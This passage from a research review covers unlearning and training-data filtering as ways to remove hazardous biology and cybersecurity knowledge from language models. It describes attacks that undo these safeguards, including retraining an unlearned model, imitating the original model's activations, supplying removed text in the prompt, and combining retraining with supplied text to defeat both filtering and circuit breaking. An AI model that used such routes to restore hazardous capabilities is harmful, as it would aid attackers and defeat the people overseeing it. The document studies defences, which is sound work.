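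Xiao and colleagues also propose a reason why the forgetting is fragile. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. Activations vary a lot along a few directions that many texts share, called the dominant components, and only a little along thousands of others, called the minor components. NPO and the other unlearning methods they examined mostly change the dominant components, and further training quickly reverses those changes.

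In their approximate theory, the share of a change that returns along a given direction is 1 − exp(−cσ²T), where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of further training steps and c is a constant. By the time 95 percent of a change has returned along one direction, only about 3 percent has returned along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula is a rough guide because it treats the network as nearly linear.

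The repair, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before it computes the loss, so that forgetting relies on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that disrupts the layers thought to store facts. They did not add it to NPO, which works on answer probabilities rather than directly on activations. The table gives accuracy in percent after unlearning and again after further training. CIR is an earlier technique that filters common directions out of each weight update.

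| Method | Biology: unlearned, retrained | Cybersecurity: unlearned, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 25.9, 66.7 | 23.9, 57.1 |
| NPO + SAM | 29.2, 61.9 | 27.7, 57.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9, 58.8 | 27.3, 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1, 57.5 | 26.0, 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1, 29.7 | 20.2, 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 25.9, 31.4 | 26.2, 28.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8, 26.4 | 25.9, 31.6 |

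Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU does little by itself but adds to CIR's effect. SAM, which barely helped NPO, did slightly better than MCU in cybersecurity when each was combined with CIR. The differences among the last three rows are uncertain because the held-out groups contain only about 29 biology and 41 cybersecurity questions. The difference between these rows and NPO is far too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

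The best combination also left general knowledge almost intact. After biology unlearning, the model scored 64.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.1 percent for the original model and 51.9 percent with NPO. The combination also resisted an attack in which the attacker had a copy of the original model and trained the unlearned model to imitate the original's activations. Accuracy reached only 28.0 percent in biology and 28.7 percent in cybersecurity. Xiao and colleagues have not tested the combination against adversarial prompts, and their models had at most 9 billion parameters.

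### How much forgetting is enough

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, distinguishes three depths of forgetting. A model may stop giving an answer, its internal representation of the answer may weaken, or the model may become equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. Shankar and colleagues call only the last true forgetting. They conclude that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, but that no method they reviewed achieves it.

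That requirement may be too strict. Deeb and Roger note that safety might only require making the information hard enough to extract. They aim for removal anyway because the difficulty of extraction is hard to measure, and researchers have tended to overestimate it. The right standard also depends on who has the weights. The adversarial prompts are the more worrying result if only the developer has them, while the relearning results matter more if anyone can download them.

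Łucki and colleagues accept that further training can always restore knowledge of a subject, but they object that the knowledge returns disproportionately fast. A fair target would be for an unlearned model to need as much training to recover the subject as a model that never knew it would need to learn it. Testing this requires building a model that never knew the subject, for comparison.

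## Models trained without hazardous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how a model behaves when it has never read about a hazardous subject. They trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the kind of biology that WMDP covers. The filtered models are close to the retrained model that NPO is meant to imitate, so they show roughly what NPO could achieve if it worked perfectly.

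### Filtering the training text

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material.

The filter starts with a list of key terms that a language model drew up from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology collection. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, stay in the training data. The strict version of the filter removes the rest. A gentler version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last stage it passes the suspect documents to a small classifier, which keeps the harmless ones. The gentler version removed about 5 percent of documents in that stage, compared with 9 percent for the strict version.

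The classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model, so filtering adds little computation for a developer who is about to train a model. A developer who already has one must repeat the entire training run, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

The filtered models don't exactly match the retrained model that Zhang and colleagues define, because that definition assumes a known forget set, and a filter can only estimate which documents belong in it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues later acknowledged in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that this filter also removed many harmless documents.

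### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second test of 1,076 questions, in which they showed the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no loss on tests of common sense, text comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

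The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules so that hazardous text produces internal activations unrelated to those it originally produced, while activations for harmless text stay the same. The model then can't use a hazardous passage normally, even one in its prompt. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

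Filtering was much harder to undo than defences added after training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on WMDP's biology collection for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the other defences. The NPO model that Fan and colleagues tested had regained nearly all its accuracy after 60 examples. The two studies used different models and attacks, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, while it had no effect on the filtered models.

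Resisting a 10,000-step attack may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost, and their own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power, and report that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, since it includes test questions that an attacker wouldn't need. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, which may be much harder to collect.

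The evidence is also limited to one subject and to small models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Filtering toxic text out of training data has worked less well in other studies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better at keeping out precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than at preventing general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues add that larger models, which learn more from each example, might need more extensive filtering. They also leave open whether filtering can separate closely linked skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

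### The open-book test

The filtered models lack the knowledge about as thoroughly as an unlearned model could be expected to, so they are a good test of the ununlearning argument. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in WMDP's collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert would know the answer, a non-expert would struggle, and a non-expert with the abstract would find the question trivial. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt.

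The filtered models did well once they had the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not, whether or not their training text had been filtered. No defence worked when the researchers trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

| Defence | Further training alone | Supplied text alone | Further training and supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
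| Circuit breaking | Fails | Resists | Fails |
| Both | Resists | Resists | Fails |

This experiment confirms what Shumailov and colleagues had argued from a toy example, that a model can use hazardous facts it never learned. The test was easy, though, because the abstract contained each answer. The models had to read and apply a fact, but they did not have to infer a rule from examples, as in Bai's theorems, or learn a laboratory skill.

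O'Brien and colleagues reply that a user who can find the text gains little from the model, because they could read it themselves. This is convincing for the test, where the abstract made each question trivial for a non-expert, but less so when the user can't follow the right paper, or when the answer is spread over thirty papers and the model does the searching. Human experts search the web in their own field better than non-experts do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model trained without hazardous text would still be less useful to an attacker, even with a search engine, than one trained on it. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. It is probably the most important missing experiment, since it would show how much protection filtering still gives once a model can look things up.

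A model's ability to use text supplied in its prompt can be an advantage. A company that keeps its weights private could train a model without hazardous biology, keep the removed material in a database, and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, who would then get the full capability. This doesn't help with open-weight models, because their users can give them any text they can find.

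### Why matching the outputs is not enough

Filtering requires a new training run. A possible alternative is to train an existing model to answer exactly as a filtered one would. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second on the English text alone. The second model, which they call the oracle, never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained.

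When trained on Korean again, the matched model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A network that started from random weights and was trained to match the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. A second experiment, in which the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

A model with only two weights shows how identical behaviour can hide such a difference. Suppose its output is a × b × x, and compare two versions. Both have a = 0, but b is 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Both output zero for every x, so any loss computed from their outputs is the same for both. Suppose both are then trained to output x, using the single example x = 1, half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. After one step, a × b is 0.4 in the first version and 0.001 in the second. The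 first version has moved 400 times as far because most of its old solution was still in b, hidden only by the zero in a.

NPO's loss also depends only on outputs, so even an NPO model that answered exactly like the retrained one might relearn quickly. Sharpness-aware minimization partly addresses this by also computing the loss at nearby weights. Training with an output loss can still produce a robust model, however. Lee and colleagues trained two networks with the same loss and the same oracle, one starting from the old weights and the other from random weights, and only the one that started from random weights was robust.

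In practice a developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher and trained a fresh student to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. Knowledge that is still in the teacher's weights but no longer affects its outputs should not pass to the student. With three unlearning methods, the distilled students relearned the removed material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation depends on a good teacher, though. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic experiment, where the teacher was only 62 percent accurate on the sums it was supposed to retain, compared with 80 percent for the best method.

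Distilling into a fresh network takes nearly as much computation as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO, a version that uses less computation by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting over. It shrinks all the weights, adds random noise, and then uses distillation to repair the model. More damage makes the model more robust but the repair longer. At its strongest setting in the small experiments, UNDO matched the robustness of filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels on only 0.01 percent of the training text, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

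The results on WMDP were more modest. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, but it lowered the general-knowledge score on MMLU by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation text, equal to 0.015 percent of the original training data. This explanation is plausible, and a large developer could test it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to the cost.

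None of this would help with the open-book test, because a distilled model that behaved like a filtered one would presumably use a supplied abstract just as well as the filtered one.

### What developers do in practice

By 2025 several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training text. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

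The details of filtering probably matter a great deal. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. This seems to conflict with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, but Casper and colleagues say that comparisons are difficult because developers often don't report, in the documents they publish with models, how much data they filtered or how much computation they used to do it. OpenAI did test its models against deliberate retraining before release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

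The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising, especially for broad fields of knowledge, and as a way to make open-weight models harder to tamper with. It describes unlearning as a more targeted method that can damage other abilities and that further training can undo. It also notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so outsiders can't easily tell how common either method is.

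Two other documents favour filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls control of the training data a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after modification. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but warns that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. Both documents are recommendations and give little indication of what companies actually do.

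### The dispute over unlearning for safety

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that "unlearning" covers two aims: removing the influence of particular training data and suppressing particular outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its developers left out unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw something very like him because the training set includes people's own photographs of the character.

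They also note that dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from harmless knowledge, since someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. This problem affects filtering as much as unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the separation can be easier than the chemistry example implies, at least for specialist biology in a small model. Its filter removed less than a tenth of the documents, which eliminated most of the hazardous knowledge and preserved unrelated abilities. But a model that reasons better could derive more from the remaining documents, so the same filter might protect less.

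*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that removing dangerous knowledge can make a model less safe. A model with no knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to detect them in the code it writes. The damage from repeated rounds of unlearning can also add up, because each round starts from a model that the last one degraded. The paper considers unlearning most viable for privacy and recommends treating it as one of several components when the goal is safety. Bogen and colleagues largely agree and advise policymakers to expect reasonable efforts from developers, not perfect results.

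*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for focusing on who should receive the knowledge. The same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and unlearning treats them alike. Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories, requiring proof of identity for some and a professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate, for the riskiest. The system would refuse everyone else by default. An attacker could no longer get around the restrictions by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, because the pieces would need a credential too.

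Identity checks can cost under $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The burden would fall almost entirely on biologists, and those in countries without a recognized certificate might have no way to qualify. Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a privacy risk. The proposal is untested, and a credential doesn't show what its holder intends. It also requires a company to control access to the model, so it can't protect a model that anyone can download.

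Access controls don't make unlearning redundant, since a company could use both. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says developers are increasingly combining safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. A good reason to do so, according to the update, is that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. *Deep Ignorance* also offers some direct support, since models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one.

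A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it stops attacks the first one misses. If two safeguards each stop half of all attacks and their failures are independent, a quarter of attacks succeed. But an attacker who has the weights can defeat both circuit breaking and filtering by disabling the first with further training and then supplying the text that filtering removed. If the model stays on the company's servers, an outsider usually can't do that training.
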